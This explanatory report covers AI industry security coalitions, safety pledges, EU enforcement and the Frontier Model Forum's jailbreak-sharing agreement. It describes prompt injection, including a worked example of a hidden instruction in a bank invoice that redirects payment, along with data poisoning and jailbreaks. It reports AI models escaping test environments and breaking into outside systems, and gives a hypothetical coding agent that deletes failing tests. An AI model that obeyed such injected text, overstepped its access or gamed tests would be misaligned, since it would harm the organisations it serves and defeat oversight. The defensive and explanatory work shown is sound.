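# Industry coalitions for secure AI and how AI developers form shared safety commitments

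## What AI companies do together on security and safety

Industry coalitions for secure AI are groups of competing AI companies that cooperate to protect AI systems from attack and limit the harm those systems can do. Members write technical guidance together, warn one another about threats, and sign joint promises about how they will test and guard their models. A government often brings them together. The best-known participants are frontier developers, companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability of the time, such as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Chip makers and cloud providers also take part.

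The current run of joint pledges began in July 2023, when seven companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. In September 2026, six companies signed an accord with President Donald Trump. Between those dates, the European Union introduced a law backed by fines, so only some of what AI companies now sign has legal consequences. The vocabulary doesn't make it easy to tell which, and the word "framework" alone has two quite different meanings in this field.

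### Security, safety and alignment

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment with advisers from more than 30 countries and international bodies, defines security as resilience to technical interference, such as a cyberattack or a leak of source code. The usual example is an attacker stealing a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training that determine how it turns an input into an output. Someone who copies the weights can run the model without whatever protections the developer had placed around it.

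Safety is broader than security. Bengio and colleagues call a system safe if it is unlikely to cause harm, whether through malicious misuse or malfunction. If a hospital's chatbot tells a nurse the wrong dose of a drug and following that advice harms a patient, that is a safety failure, even though nobody broke into the system or meant any harm.

Alignment is about whether a model pursues what its developers intend. Some writers measure it against the intentions of users or of society as a whole, which are harder to define. Suppose someone asks a coding agent, an AI system that carries out long tasks with software tools, to repair a program that fails its tests, and the agent deletes the tests. The agent is secure in the sense that no attacker tampered with it, and the deletion may hurt no one. But the agent is misaligned, because it tried to get a test run with no failures when its developers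 wanted it to produce working software.

Real incidents can fall under all three headings at once. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four cases that Anthropic disclosed, in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and then accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation. These were security breaches for those organisations and safety failures for Anthropic, and they were also alignment failures to the extent that the models did something their developers had not intended.

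Coalition texts categorize safety and security work differently. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight commitments by companies under the headings of safety, security and trust. Under security, the companies promised to protect unreleased model weights and reward outsiders who report flaws. Under safety, they promised red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker to find a system's weaknesses. Alignment had no heading of its own, but the six signatories of the September 2026 accord agreed to monitor their models' alignment and capabilities during both training and deployment.

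### What a coalition is, and four things it can produce

In an industry coalition, competing companies work together on AI security or safety. Some coalitions are standing bodies, with members, committees and a continuing programme. Others are signed groups, which may be little more than a list of companies that signed a text. The September 2026 accord falls somewhere between the two, since its signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. A convener, which can be a government, a foundation or one of the companies, brings the companies together and usually controls the draft.

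Joint work results in four kinds of document, and the differences between them matter more than the titles on their covers.

A secure AI framework is a technical document, written by engineers, that sets out threats, controls and responsibilities for protecting AI systems from attack and misuse. A control is any measure that reduces a risk, such as limiting which employees can open the files that hold a model's weights. At the Coalition for Secure AI, which works under the standards organisation OASIS Open, anyone who accepts the contributor licence can add to a draft, and a board with one vote per sponsoring organisation approves the official version. The guidance binds no one, including the companies whose engineers wrote it, unless it is copied into a contract or a law. Even without a legal obligation, a company that ignores it may suffer a break-in that one of the controls would have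 stopped, or lose a customer that wanted to see the controls in place.

An information-sharing agreement is closer to an ordinary contract. In 2023 the companies at the White House promised to set up or join a forum for sharing information about advances in frontier capabilities, emerging threats and attempts to get around safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, is one such forum. The members and their lawyers write the agreement, which binds the companies that sign it, and outsiders do not normally see the full text. The consequences of a breach depend on the terms, but a member that leaked a rival's warning could expect the others to stop sending it warnings, and might face a legal claim. The terms also determine whether members have to contribute anything, so an agreement can set strict rules for handling information without requiring any member to share it.

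A shared safety commitment is a public promise about safety that several companies make in the same words. The companies agree on the text with the convener, and it covers only those that sign it. Seven companies signed the White House's voluntary commitments on 21 July 2023 (White House, *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). Eight more signed on 12 September 2023 (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023), and a sixteenth on 26 July 2024 (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions*, 2024).

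The 2023 commitments do not cover every product a signatory makes. Where they mention particular models, they apply only to generative models more powerful overall than any on the market at the time, and the text lists GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the models used for comparison. The promises to red-team new releases and publish a report on each one therefore did not extend to systems the public was already using.

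The texts mostly do not specify what happens when a company ignores its pledge. O'Brien and Miller, who covered the first signing in 2023, noted that some of the commitments called for third-party oversight without settling who would audit the companies or hold them to account. Trump called the 2026 accord "morally binding", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The phrase fits pledges in general, since a company that breaks one faces only embarrassment unless some other body of law applies.

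A code or standard backed by law can look much like a pledge, even down to its list of signatories. The leading example is the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in 2025. Independent experts drafted it, in a process run by the European Commission's AI Office, to show how the makers of general-purpose models can meet their duties under the EU AI Act. Signing is voluntary, and Bengio and colleagues report that more than two dozen companies had signed by December 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The duties, however, are compulsory for every provider the Act covers, whether or not it has signed. Mätzler explains in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that a provider must either follow the Code or satisfy its three chapters some other way.

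A company that ignores the Code must therefore prove compliance another way. If it ignores the underlying duties, the Commission can evaluate its models, restrict their access to the European market and fine it up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, lists the legal steps: the AI Office can request documents under Article 91 of the Act, examine a model under Article 92, order corrective measures under Article 93 and impose fines under Article 101. The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026.

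The same law has produced a second code, on telling people when content is AI-generated. More than 180 organisations had signed it by the end of July 2026, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

### A shared commitment and a company's own framework

The second meaning of "framework" is a frontier safety framework, a company's published policy for testing its own models for severe risks and responding to what it finds. It focuses on what the company will do if a model turns out to be dangerous. Secure AI frameworks, by contrast, are written jointly by competing companies for anyone to use, and deal mostly with defence against attackers.

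Most of these policies are based on if-then commitments. The developer names a capability in advance and states what it will do if testing finds that a model has that capability. For example, if a model could give a novice meaningful help in making a biological weapon, the developer will tighten security around the weights, restrict who can use the model and monitor its use in real time.

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in which each promised to publish its own safety framework. The resulting frameworks vary a good deal. In the versions that Bengio and colleagues compared, OpenAI commits to halting further development of a model that reaches its "critical" tier until its safeguards are adequate. Meta will not release a model that it rates as high risk, and stops development at the tier above. Nvidia scores its models from one to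 five, and a model that scores five needs approval from an independent committee, such as its AI ethics committee. xAI bases its thresholds on scores from public tests for dangerous capabilities. Most of the frameworks cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and models that act on their own, but only a minority also cover risks such as unlawful discrimination at scale.

An outsider can easily check whether a signatory has published a framework, but will struggle to tell whether one company's "high" is stricter than another's. A developer can also rewrite its own framework whenever it likes, and 12 companies published or updated one in 2025. A signatory can break or withdraw from a shared commitment but can't rewrite it alone, so the original text stays on record with the company's name on it.

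### Self-regulation and regulation

Under self-regulation, companies write the rules that apply to them, check their own compliance and decide what to do about violations, whereas under regulation a public authority does this using legal powers. As a simple test, if a company can avoid a rule by not agreeing to it, the arrangement is self-regulation.

A pledge is still self-regulation by that test, even when a president convenes it. Basu describes the September 2026 accord as formalising industry self-regulation, and Mascellino notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements. The companies did agree to bring in independent outside auditors and to have board committees oversee the work, but a company can fully keep a promise of outside auditing even if no one could have compelled it to do so.

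Opinions differ on whether pledges lead to regulation or replace it. Under the 2023 text, the companies intended their promises to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. The 2026 accord says more loosely that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, signed it and called it "a start". David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, presented it as the companies accepting responsibility and did not suggest that anything more had to follow.

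Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) argue in *From Principles to Rules* that self-regulation will not reduce the risks of frontier AI to an acceptable level, because developers' incentives do not match the public interest. But they also assume that developers are best placed to invent new safety practices, that regulators have limited expertise and access to information, and that many safety practices are still immature, so detailed rules would soon be out of date. They therefore recommend starting with broad legal principles, such as a duty to make frontier systems safe and secure, while regulators and third parties closely monitor how each developer complies. The rules should then become more specific as regulators learn. Someone who doubts that regulators can learn fast enough, or who thinks that commercial incentives already push companies towards safety, will put more weight on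 voluntary measures by companies.

In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained afterwards that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post, 高 reports.

A voluntary practice can also become a legal requirement. Companies first adopted frontier safety frameworks voluntarily, but California's SB 53 now sets transparency rules for the frameworks and for incident reporting. Companies still write their own frameworks, but they must now publish them.

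### Commitments, codes and enforcement, 2023 to 2026

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July 2023 | 2023 White House commitments: first seven companies | White House |
| 12 September 2023 | 2023 White House commitments: eight more companies | White House |
| November 2023 | AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park | Bengio and colleagues |
| May 2024 | Seoul commitments: first 16 companies | Bengio and colleagues |
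| 26 July 2024 | 2023 White House commitments: sixteenth company | White House |
| 1 August 2024 | EU AI Act in force | Xinhua |
| December 2024 | Pledges by 17 Chinese companies, through the AI Industry Alliance of China | Bengio and colleagues |
| 2025 | EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Bengio and colleagues |
| 2 August 2025 | Start of EU duties for general-purpose models | 高 |
| 2 August 2026 | Start of EU enforcement powers over those models | Mätzler |
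| 24 August 2026 | First information requests from the EU AI Office | Mätzler |
| 29 September 2026 | September 2026 accord: six companies | Mascellino |
| 2 December 2026 | End of the EU transition period for machine-readable marking of AI output | 高 |

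## Secure AI frameworks and the coalition that writes them

The threats and controls in a secure AI framework relate to particular assets worth protecting. For a bank that trains a model to spot fraudulent payments, these include the training records, the model's weights, the servers that run the model and the application that shows alerts to staff. In data poisoning, an attacker slips mislabelled payments into the training records, which can teach the model to overlook a type of fraud. In model theft, an attacker copies the weights, and can then test fraudulent payments on the copy until one gets through. Getting a fraudulent payment past the model this way is model evasion. Supply chain compromise is tampering with something the bank obtained from outside, such as a software library or a ready-made model. If the model reads text, an attacker can also hide instructions in that text, which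 is prompt injection.

The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026), from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), uses these five headings for the risks in Google's Secure AI Framework (SAIF). CoSAI's work began with SAIF, which Google published in 2023. Google Cloud, which bases its supply chain guidance on SAIF, argues that AI development resembles ordinary software development, so existing security measures should adapt to it readily. The main obstacle is that nobody can read a model's weights the way an engineer reads source code. A buyer who can't inspect a model for tampering has to rely on records of who made it and how.

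In October 2023 Google proposed that developers sign their models, that sites hosting models put a badge on the signed ones, and that the systems that build models log everything that went into them (Google, 2023). This only works if other companies do it too. Adkins and Venables (2024), two Google security executives, made the same argument about industry frameworks in general in *Introducing the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) and founding member organizations*. They announced CoSAI on 18 July 2024, after a year spent assembling it. It had 14 founding companies and was hosted by OASIS Open.

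SAIF still belongs to Google. CoSAI's charter (2024) keeps SAIF separate from CoSAI and lets Google decide which parts of SAIF to contribute. The charter covers attacks such as model theft, data poisoning and prompt injection, and excludes what it calls content safety, including bias and misinformation.

### How CoSAI makes decisions

Technical participation is free, so sponsors pay for the coalition's work and get votes in return. According to CoSAI, Google, IBM, Intel, Microsoft, Nvidia and PayPal were Premier Sponsors at the launch, while Amazon, Anthropic, OpenAI and five others were founding sponsors without that title. Meta became a Premier Sponsor in February 2026, and OASIS Open (2026) listed EY, Snyk, Trend Micro and Zscaler among the other Premier Sponsors. CoSAI counted 45 partner organisations in June 2025 and "more than 45" in April 2026, so its growth seems to have slowed after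 the first year.

The Project Governing Board approves official documents and controls the budget, while a Technical Steering Committee runs the technical programme. Under CoSAI's governance rules (2024), which the board revised in October 2025, each Premier or founding sponsor may appoint one member of the committee. The board also gives committee seats to at least two people from outside the sponsors, with no more than one for each workstream. The committee picks one of these outsiders to vote on the board, because picking a sponsor's representative would give that company a second vote.

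A document starts in a workstream, a group of contributors who write drafts in public on GitHub, a site for collaborative software projects. They decide most changes by lazy consensus, meaning a proposal passes unless someone objects in time. Anyone proposing a major change must allow at least seven working days for comments.

A final version requires a formal vote by the steering committee, not just lazy consensus. Once the workstream's leads have secured agreement among the contributors, the committee and the board have five days to review the text before the committee votes. If the committee approves the text, the board issues a call for consensus lasting three to five days and can also hold a vote. The two review periods total at most ten days, which is short for a technical document of 30 pages or more, so critics outside the committees do better to comment on the drafts.

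CoSAI licenses its work for anyone to reuse, with documents under CC-BY 4.0, which allows copying and adaptation with credit, and code under Apache 2.0. Contributors sign an agreement that covers their text and code, and promise not to assert patents against people who use their work. CoSAI requires the agreement partly so that a document can later move through OASIS's standards process and possibly on to ISO, the international standards body.

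### What the four workstreams produce

Model files are a supply chain risk because many developers still distribute them in pickle, a format that can run hidden code as soon as a program opens the file. Srinivasan and Rao (2026), who chair CoSAI's steering committee and work at Anthropic and IBM, describe a 2025 attack called nullifAI that used two models on Hugging Face. The attackers corrupted the files so that the scanner meant to catch them produced errors. Loading one of the models opened a connection that let the attackers run commands on the user's machine.

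The workstream's first paper, CoSAI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025), covers threats to data, infrastructure, models and applications. Its second, *Signing ML Artifacts* (CoSAI, September 2025), covers a single control, signing. The publisher of a model runs each file through a hash function, which produces a short digest that changes if anyone alters the file. The publisher lists the digests in a manifest and signs it with a private key. Before loading the model, the adopter's software recalculates the digests, compares them with the manifest, and checks the signature against the publisher's certificate. If either check fails, the software refuses the model. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF, 2025) has released a common format for these signatures and tools to make and check them.

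A valid signature supports a claim of integrity, meaning that the files are the ones the publisher released. A claim of provenance adds a record of how the model was produced. CoSAI's *Building Trust in AI Supply Chains* recommends starting with integrity, then linking each model's signature to those of its dependencies, and finally adding structured attestations, which are signed statements in a standard form.

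Adopters should also identify a model by its digest instead of its name. Attackers have re-registered deleted accounts on Hugging Face and uploaded malicious models under the old names, and some of those models later appeared in Google's and Microsoft's catalogues. A valid signature doesn't show that a model is safe, because a malicious publisher can sign a malicious model. Srinivasan and Rao therefore also want adopters to test how a model behaves. In October 2026, CoSAI introduced the Artifact Integrity Maturity Model to help companies decide how much of this assurance they need.

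The Defenders workstream writes for the people who protect AI systems and respond to attacks on them. It published an incident response guide in October 2025, and the board approved its *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* on 26 May 2026.

The responsibility framework divides an AI system into five layers: the business that uses it, the information it handles, the application, the platform that runs it, and the model. An adopter breaks its system into components and names exactly one accountable party for each. CoSAI suggests spending the first 30 days listing every AI system and supplier and looking for components that nobody owns. Over the next 90 days, the adopter rewrites its supplier contracts to match, sets up a committee with a lead for each layer, and rehearses an incident. It spends the rest of the first year making these practices routine.

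CoSAI also grades agents from L0, for those that only provide information, to L5, for those that act across different areas without supervision. An adopter needs more evidence at higher levels. Quarterly tests of the override are enough if a person approves the agent's plans, but if the agent works alone and people handle only exceptions, the adopter should test the kill switch every month or after each deployment. In September 2026 the workstream added *Zero Trust for AI Systems*, which treats an AI system as a possible insider threat to the company that runs it.

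The main output on risk governance is the CoSAI Risk Map, which sorts assets, risks and controls into data, infrastructure, model and application. A company can download it from GitHub and check its own systems against it line by line. The map is most useful when an attack crosses from one team's area into another's. In the nullifAI case, a machine learning team might have chosen the model while another team managed the servers where the hidden code ran.

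The workstream has also started a group on AI-written code. The group's first principle is that an AI should not review code it wrote, but Srinivasan and Rao report that most companies' software pipelines don't enforce this. The charter also promised a checklist and a scorecard for judging a company's readiness, but neither is among the publications that CoSAI (2026) listed in a review of its second year.

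CoSAI added its fourth workstream in 2025 to cover AI agents. An attack that August showed why agents' credentials matter. Attackers stole the access tokens that connected Drift, an AI chatbot, to its customers' accounts at Salesforce, a provider of customer databases. Over ten days they copied data from more than 700 organisations. Every request looked like Drift's normal activity, so the victims' security tools raised no alarm.

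CoSAI's *Model Context Protocol Security* (2026) covers the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools and data. It sorts almost forty threats into twelve categories and separates old security problems that agents make worse from new ones. Adopters give each agent its own identity, access to only the tools its task requires, and tokens that expire quickly. A thief would have far less time to use such a token than the Drift attackers had, because the tokens they stole never expired. Version 2.0, released in September 2026, grew out of questions about delegation, such as how to track a user's permission when one agent passes a task to a second, which then passes it to a third.

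### A hidden instruction in a bank's invoice

Suppose a bank uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers. The agent reads invoices, compares them with orders and schedules payments. The bank bought the agent as a finished application from a software company, which built it on a frontier developer's model. An invoice then arrives containing an instruction, in white text on a white background, to send the money to a different account. CoSAI works through a similar attack on a customer service chatbot in its responsibility framework, and the same division of duties fits the bank.

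The software company, as application developer, is responsible for checking inputs such as the invoice before the model reads them, and could strip out any text that a human reader wouldn't see. The bank decides which mailboxes and records the agent may open.

If a command hidden in an invoice reaches the model, the model should treat it as part of the invoice and not follow it. The frontier developer is accountable for how easily an attacker can manipulate the base model, and for documenting its known weaknesses. Nobody should rely on the model's resistance alone. Srinivasan and Rao list the separation of instructions from data among the traditional security assumptions that no longer hold once AI is involved.

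A control in the payment system is much stronger, because it can work even when the attack has completely fooled the model. The bank sets a rule that a supplier's account number can't change until an employee has confirmed the new one by telephone. The software company enforces the rule in ordinary code, outside the model. CoSAI's principle for agents is that natural language must never be able to change what an agent has permission to do. This matters here because the attacker can act only through a sentence in the invoice.

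The bank is also accountable for identity and access. CoSAI gives the example of an invoice agent that makes fraudulent payments through a shared service account and leaves no clear audit trail. If the bank's agent has its own account, investigators can see at once which payments it made, and the bank can suspend it without locking out anyone else.

Once a payment is under way, the bank needs a way to stop the agent. The software company builds the override, and the bank decides who can use it and when. In CoSAI's sample scheme, the agent pauses within a minute of a policy breach and halts completely within ten seconds of a safety violation. The application should also log each request to the payment system, including the amount and account number, so that the bank's incident team can find any other invoices that use the same trick.

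The software company owns many of these controls because the bank bought a finished product. If the bank had built the agent itself, more of them would fall to the bank. CoSAI sets this out for each kind of text that reaches the model:

| What the model reads | Bank runs the agent on rented servers | Bank builds the agent on a managed platform | Bank buys a finished application |
|---|---|---|---|
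| An employee's request or data | Bank | Bank | Bank |
| Standing instructions for the agent's job | Bank | Bank | Application developer |
| Documents the agent retrieves | Bank | Shared | Application developer |
| Prompts for using tools | Bank | Agent platform provider | Application developer |
| Built-in safety instructions | Model developer | Model developer | Model developer |

The table seems to make responsibility for the invoice depend on how the agent gets it, which is awkward. If an employee uploads the file, it seems to count as the employee's data, which is the bank's responsibility, but if the agent fetches the same file from a mailbox, it looks like a retrieved document, which is the software company's. On a managed platform, responsibility for retrieved documents is "shared", although CoSAI's central rule is that each component has exactly one accountable party. The most autonomous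 agents raise the same problem, because CoSAI has the application developer and the agent provider share accountability for the agents' actions.

A bank that adopts the framework should therefore settle these cases in its contracts before anything goes wrong. CoSAI deliberately sets no penalties and leaves liability to contracts, regulation and company policy, so the framework can help the bank work out whose control failed but not recover the money.

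### Other coalitions and the complaint about overlap

In July 2026, Nvidia, a Premier Sponsor of CoSAI, launched another coalition, the Open Secure AI Alliance. It set out to build an "open defense stack for agents", according to Muncaster (2026) in *NVIDIA's Open Security AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names*. SiliconANGLE reported in *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) that the alliance had more than 120 members by 4 August. That is more than twice as many organisations as CoSAI had gathered in two years, though the number of members doesn't show how much work they will do.

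CoSAI mainly publishes guidance for both open and closed models, while the alliance wants to share working software and favours open models, whose weights anyone can download. In *AI security has to be built in the open*, the alliance argues that defenders need systems they can inspect, adapt and run on their own infrastructure. It adds that when many organisations can build on capable models, competition extends from model developers to chips, applications and services. Nvidia sells chips, so it has a commercial reason to favour open models. The security argument may still be right, and a bank could learn more from a model it can inspect and modify than from one it can only query. But a developer can't recall released weights if someone finds a serious flaw.

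The alliance, now a Linux Foundation project, is also less clear than CoSAI about who makes decisions. Its home page describes its aims, the layers of software around an agent and a draft proposal open for comment, but it doesn't include a charter or voting rules, so an outsider can't tell from it how the alliance would choose between members' competing designs. CoSAI has had a published charter since the month it launched.

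Security teams now have many sources of AI guidance to choose from. The US standards agency NIST has a risk management framework for AI, ISO has a management standard, and Microsoft has a model for sharing responsibility between a cloud provider and its customers. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, published by the government agency NCSC New Zealand, covers many of the same topics as CoSAI's first paper. A security officer who consults several of these documents may find several definitions of the same risk.

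In April 2026 seven of the bodies that write this guidance, including CoSAI, NIST and the software security group OWASP, formed Multi-Organization Secure AI Coordination, or MOSAIC. According to SANS Institute's *Global AI Security Standard Organizations Gather Under MOSAIC to Reduce Fragmentation* (2026), they want to agree on what words such as "safety", "security" and "risk" mean, tell one another what they are working on, and link equivalent controls in a shared taxonomy, rather than write another framework. A bank that had already implemented one framework's controls could then look up which of another framework's requirements it had met.

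The claim that fragmentation does damage is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. SANS, a security training institute and one of MOSAIC's founders, cites its own survey, in which 60% of organisations said their teams lacked the skills to defend against current threats and 27% reported breaches linked to those gaps. Those figures measure a shortage of skills, not how many breaches happened because frameworks conflicted, and a team without enough trained people would struggle even with a single perfect framework.

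CoSAI's contributors have worried about overlap too. An early public proposal for the responsibility framework, *Shared Responsibility Model for AI*, asked whether the idea was too complex to implement, and considered adopting Microsoft's model or working with the Cloud Security Alliance on its version. It objected that Microsoft's model predated agents and left out industry and regional rules. CoSAI says the finished framework complements the others, because NIST sets out what an organisation should achieve and CoSAI sets out who should do it. CoSAI has also brought OWASP and the Cloud Security Alliance onto its steering committee.

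That answer is reasonable for the responsibility framework, which does add something. It works less well for the Risk Map, since OWASP also catalogues threats to AI and the controls against them. For threats and controls, readers gain more from MOSAIC's links between catalogues than from another catalogue.

A separate worry is that the companies that fund CoSAI also approve its documents, and many of them sell the models, cloud services and agents those documents cover. Cisco, ServiceNow, Intel, Meta, Anthropic and IBM contributed to the responsibility framework, according to CoSAI's *Who's Responsible When AI Goes Wrong?* (2026). Sellers of AI therefore helped decide which duties should fall on their customers.

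In CoSAI's defense, its drafts and mailing lists are public, anyone may contribute, and no company has more than one vote on either body. Its guidance also isn't obviously lenient toward sponsors. Under the responsibility framework, a model developer should give its customers its red-teaming results and documentation of its training data. Srinivasan and Rao name coding tools from Amazon and OpenAI, both founding sponsors, among those that researchers have successfully attacked. But they concede that CoSAI's guidance on such tools is "principled rather than prescriptive". Competing vendors can agree more easily on broad principles, but customers then have a harder time holding any vendor to them. Outside contributors can argue for stricter wording, but they can't vote on the final text without a committee seat.

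### How many companies follow the guidance

Adoption is optional, even for sponsors, and there is little evidence of how common it is. The best evidence is on model signing. Srinivasan and Rao report that in April 2026 only Nvidia's NGC catalogue and IBM's Granite models came with signatures in the common format. Hugging Face and PyTorch Hub, two major sources of models, did not require signatures, and nearly 45% of models still used the pickle format. Most companies therefore couldn't have followed CoSAI's advice to check signatures, because the models they wanted had none.

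There are only hints of how widely the rest of CoSAI's work is used. GitHub users can star a project to bookmark it, and in July 2026 CoSAI's GitHub page showed 120 stars for the agentic systems workstream, 92 for the Risk Map and 34 for risk governance. These numbers are low for guidance meant for any company that uses AI, but they may understate its reach, since a security team can download a paper and use it for years without starring the project. CoSAI tracks which papers people open on *Security Guidance & Thought Leadership*, its resources page, but publishes no totals there. Its review of its second year lists new papers and new committee members but includes no figure for how many organisations have put the guidance into practice.

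## How competitors share information about threats

CoSAI publishes its guidance publicly, but nobody could responsibly publish a prompt that gets a current model to explain how to make a nerve agent, because attackers could use it before developers fixed the weakness. A developer that finds such a prompt still has good reason to warn its competitors, whose models may have the same weakness. The Frontier Model Forum runs a private channel that six developers can use to send one another these warnings.

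### The Forum and its members

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum on 26 July 2023, five days after promising the White House that they would set up or join a body of this kind. Amazon and Meta joined on 20 May 2024, according to the Forum's *Publications* page. *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026), testimony by the Forum's executive director to a US House subcommittee in June 2026, still listed only these six members.

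The Frontier Model Forum is a 501(c)(6) non-profit, the American tax category for trade associations. Trade associations often lobby, but the Forum has a policy against it. According to its *Our mission* page, members' fees fund the Forum and members' representatives make up its operating board. The companies that use the channel therefore also control the body that runs it.

The Forum's first mandate is to identify best practices and support standards for frontier safety and security. Its second is to advance the underlying science, and Meserole puts its funding for security research and evaluations at more than $10 million. Its third is to help industry, government, academia and civil society share information. Across these mandates, the Forum concentrates on severe risks to the public, mainly from advanced cyberattacks and from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.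 The founding announcement, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, also promised to support uses of AI such as early cancer detection, but the current mandates don't include this.

To join the Forum, a company must show that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. In 2023 the founders defined a frontier model as one that exceeded the capabilities of the most advanced existing models, which few companies could claim at any given moment. The Forum now asks for a general-purpose model that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months, so a developer can be most of a year behind the leaders and still qualify.

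The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page also requires an applicant to publicly acknowledge the risks of frontier models and publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing them. The applicant's internal reviews must be able to delay or suspend a release, and it must support outside research, including third-party evaluations. It must also take part in the Forum's activities and help pay for them for at least three years. These conditions favour companies that already have safety programmes, so membership itself may not be the reason when Forum members score higher than other companies on keeping their commitments.

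### What the March 2025 agreement allows

The Frontier Model Forum spent about a year with its members' experts and lawyers working out what competitors could tell one another. Meanwhile, it tried a more limited kind of sharing, based on what members were publishing anyway. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks, which are repeatable techniques for getting past a model's safeguards, the Forum helped notify researchers at the other companies. It did the same with OpenAI's reports on malicious users. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, dated 28 March 2025, reported that every member had signed a formal agreement.

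The agreement covers three categories of information. The first is vulnerabilities, meaning flaws that undermine a model's safety, security or intended function, such as a jailbreak or a way to poison training data. The second is threats, meaning attempts to access a model without authorisation or manipulate it. A member might describe an attacker's methods or share technical traces that would help others recognise the same attacker.

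Capabilities of concern, the third category, are model abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop CBRN weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously. This is probably the hardest category for competitors to discuss, because a developer that warns rivals its model has become good at finding software flaws also reveals its own progress.

Only the six members can send and receive information under the agreement, and they don't have to share what they find, even a serious jailbreak. The agreement doesn't include governments, although Meserole notes that many developers have their own voluntary channels to the US government.

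The agreement also limits what recipients can do with a warning. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, a brief from May 2026, lists nine permitted uses, all tied to safety and security. A company that receives a jailbreak from a competitor can try it on its own model, add it to its red-teaming exercises, generate training examples that teach the model to resist it, and monitor for similar attempts. The list does not permit using the jailbreak in advertising or to improve the company's products in general. Without such limits, a developer that shared its model's weaknesses would have to trust competitors not to misuse the information.

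To keep shared information confidential, the Forum relies on legal and technical infrastructure that it says protects intellectual property and keeps the exchange within antitrust law. It doesn't describe that infrastructure in its public updates, so outsiders can't judge how well it works. The exchange's narrow scope probably helps with both intellectual property and antitrust, since rivals can more easily justify discussing a jailbreak than a price or a launch date. Some legal doubt remains, and Meserole told the subcommittee that companies need clear guidance on what they can share under antitrust and export control law.

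### What members have exchanged

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reports that members have shared information in the covered categories, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum also used the agreement to develop resources on dual-use prompts, which are questions that either a legitimate researcher or an attacker might ask, such as how a virus spreads between cells. The resources include documents on how models should answer and datasets for testing whether they follow that guidance. The Forum wrote in its May brief that sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms", but it did not name any.

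According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026), the three companies were using the Forum to help detect adversarial distillation. Distillation is training a "student" model on the answers of a more capable "teacher" model. It is adversarial when someone does it on a large scale and violates the terms of service of the teacher's developer.

Meserole presents distillation as a security problem because the student model can acquire the teacher's capabilities without its safeguards. That concern is fair, but distillation also threatens the three companies' revenue, so they would have a reason to cooperate against it even if it carried no safety risk. Their cooperation is therefore weak evidence that members would share a warning that embarrassed them or helped a rival. Meserole says clearer legal guidance on distillation would be especially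 valuable.

The Forum publishes some of its work openly, including 18 issue briefs and five technical reports by the end of July 2026. Its newest guidance is a scale for rating jailbreaks. Ferreira (2026) compares it to CVSS, the usual scoring system for software flaws, in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. Assessors score a jailbreak on how much capability it unlocks, how wide a range of tasks it works for, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover (Frontier Model Forum, *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*). A company that receives ten jailbreaks in a week could use these scores to decide which to fix first.

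Earlier in 2026, the US government had shut down access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch, over an alleged cyber jailbreak. When the model returned, Anthropic published an early draft of its own severity scale, which it had been developing with partner companies. A common scale could make such disputes easier to settle if different assessors give the same jailbreak similar scores. The Forum is still testing whether they do, and is taking public comments until 21 December 2026. All six members except Meta supplied statements of support for the launch.

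### Information sharing and incident reporting

Warning a competitor is different from reporting an incident to the authorities, though people often use "information sharing" and "incident reporting" interchangeably. In its May brief, the Forum describes information sharing as a continuing exchange that mostly happens before anything goes wrong. An incident report is a formal notice to a government body after an event that meets set criteria. Companies can report voluntarily, but usually a law, regulation or order requires it. The Forum distinguishes both from incident response, the work of containing an incident and recovering from it.

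Suppose a developer catches someone using a new jailbreak to ask about a dangerous pathogen, and closes the account before the model gives any useful help. The attempt harmed nobody, so the law may not require a report, but other developers would want to know about the jailbreak. If the user had instead obtained working instructions and acted on them, the law might require a report, and telling competitors wouldn't satisfy that requirement. Sharing within the Forum also wouldn't have answered Benifei's complaint about how the EU learned of the Hugging Face break-in.

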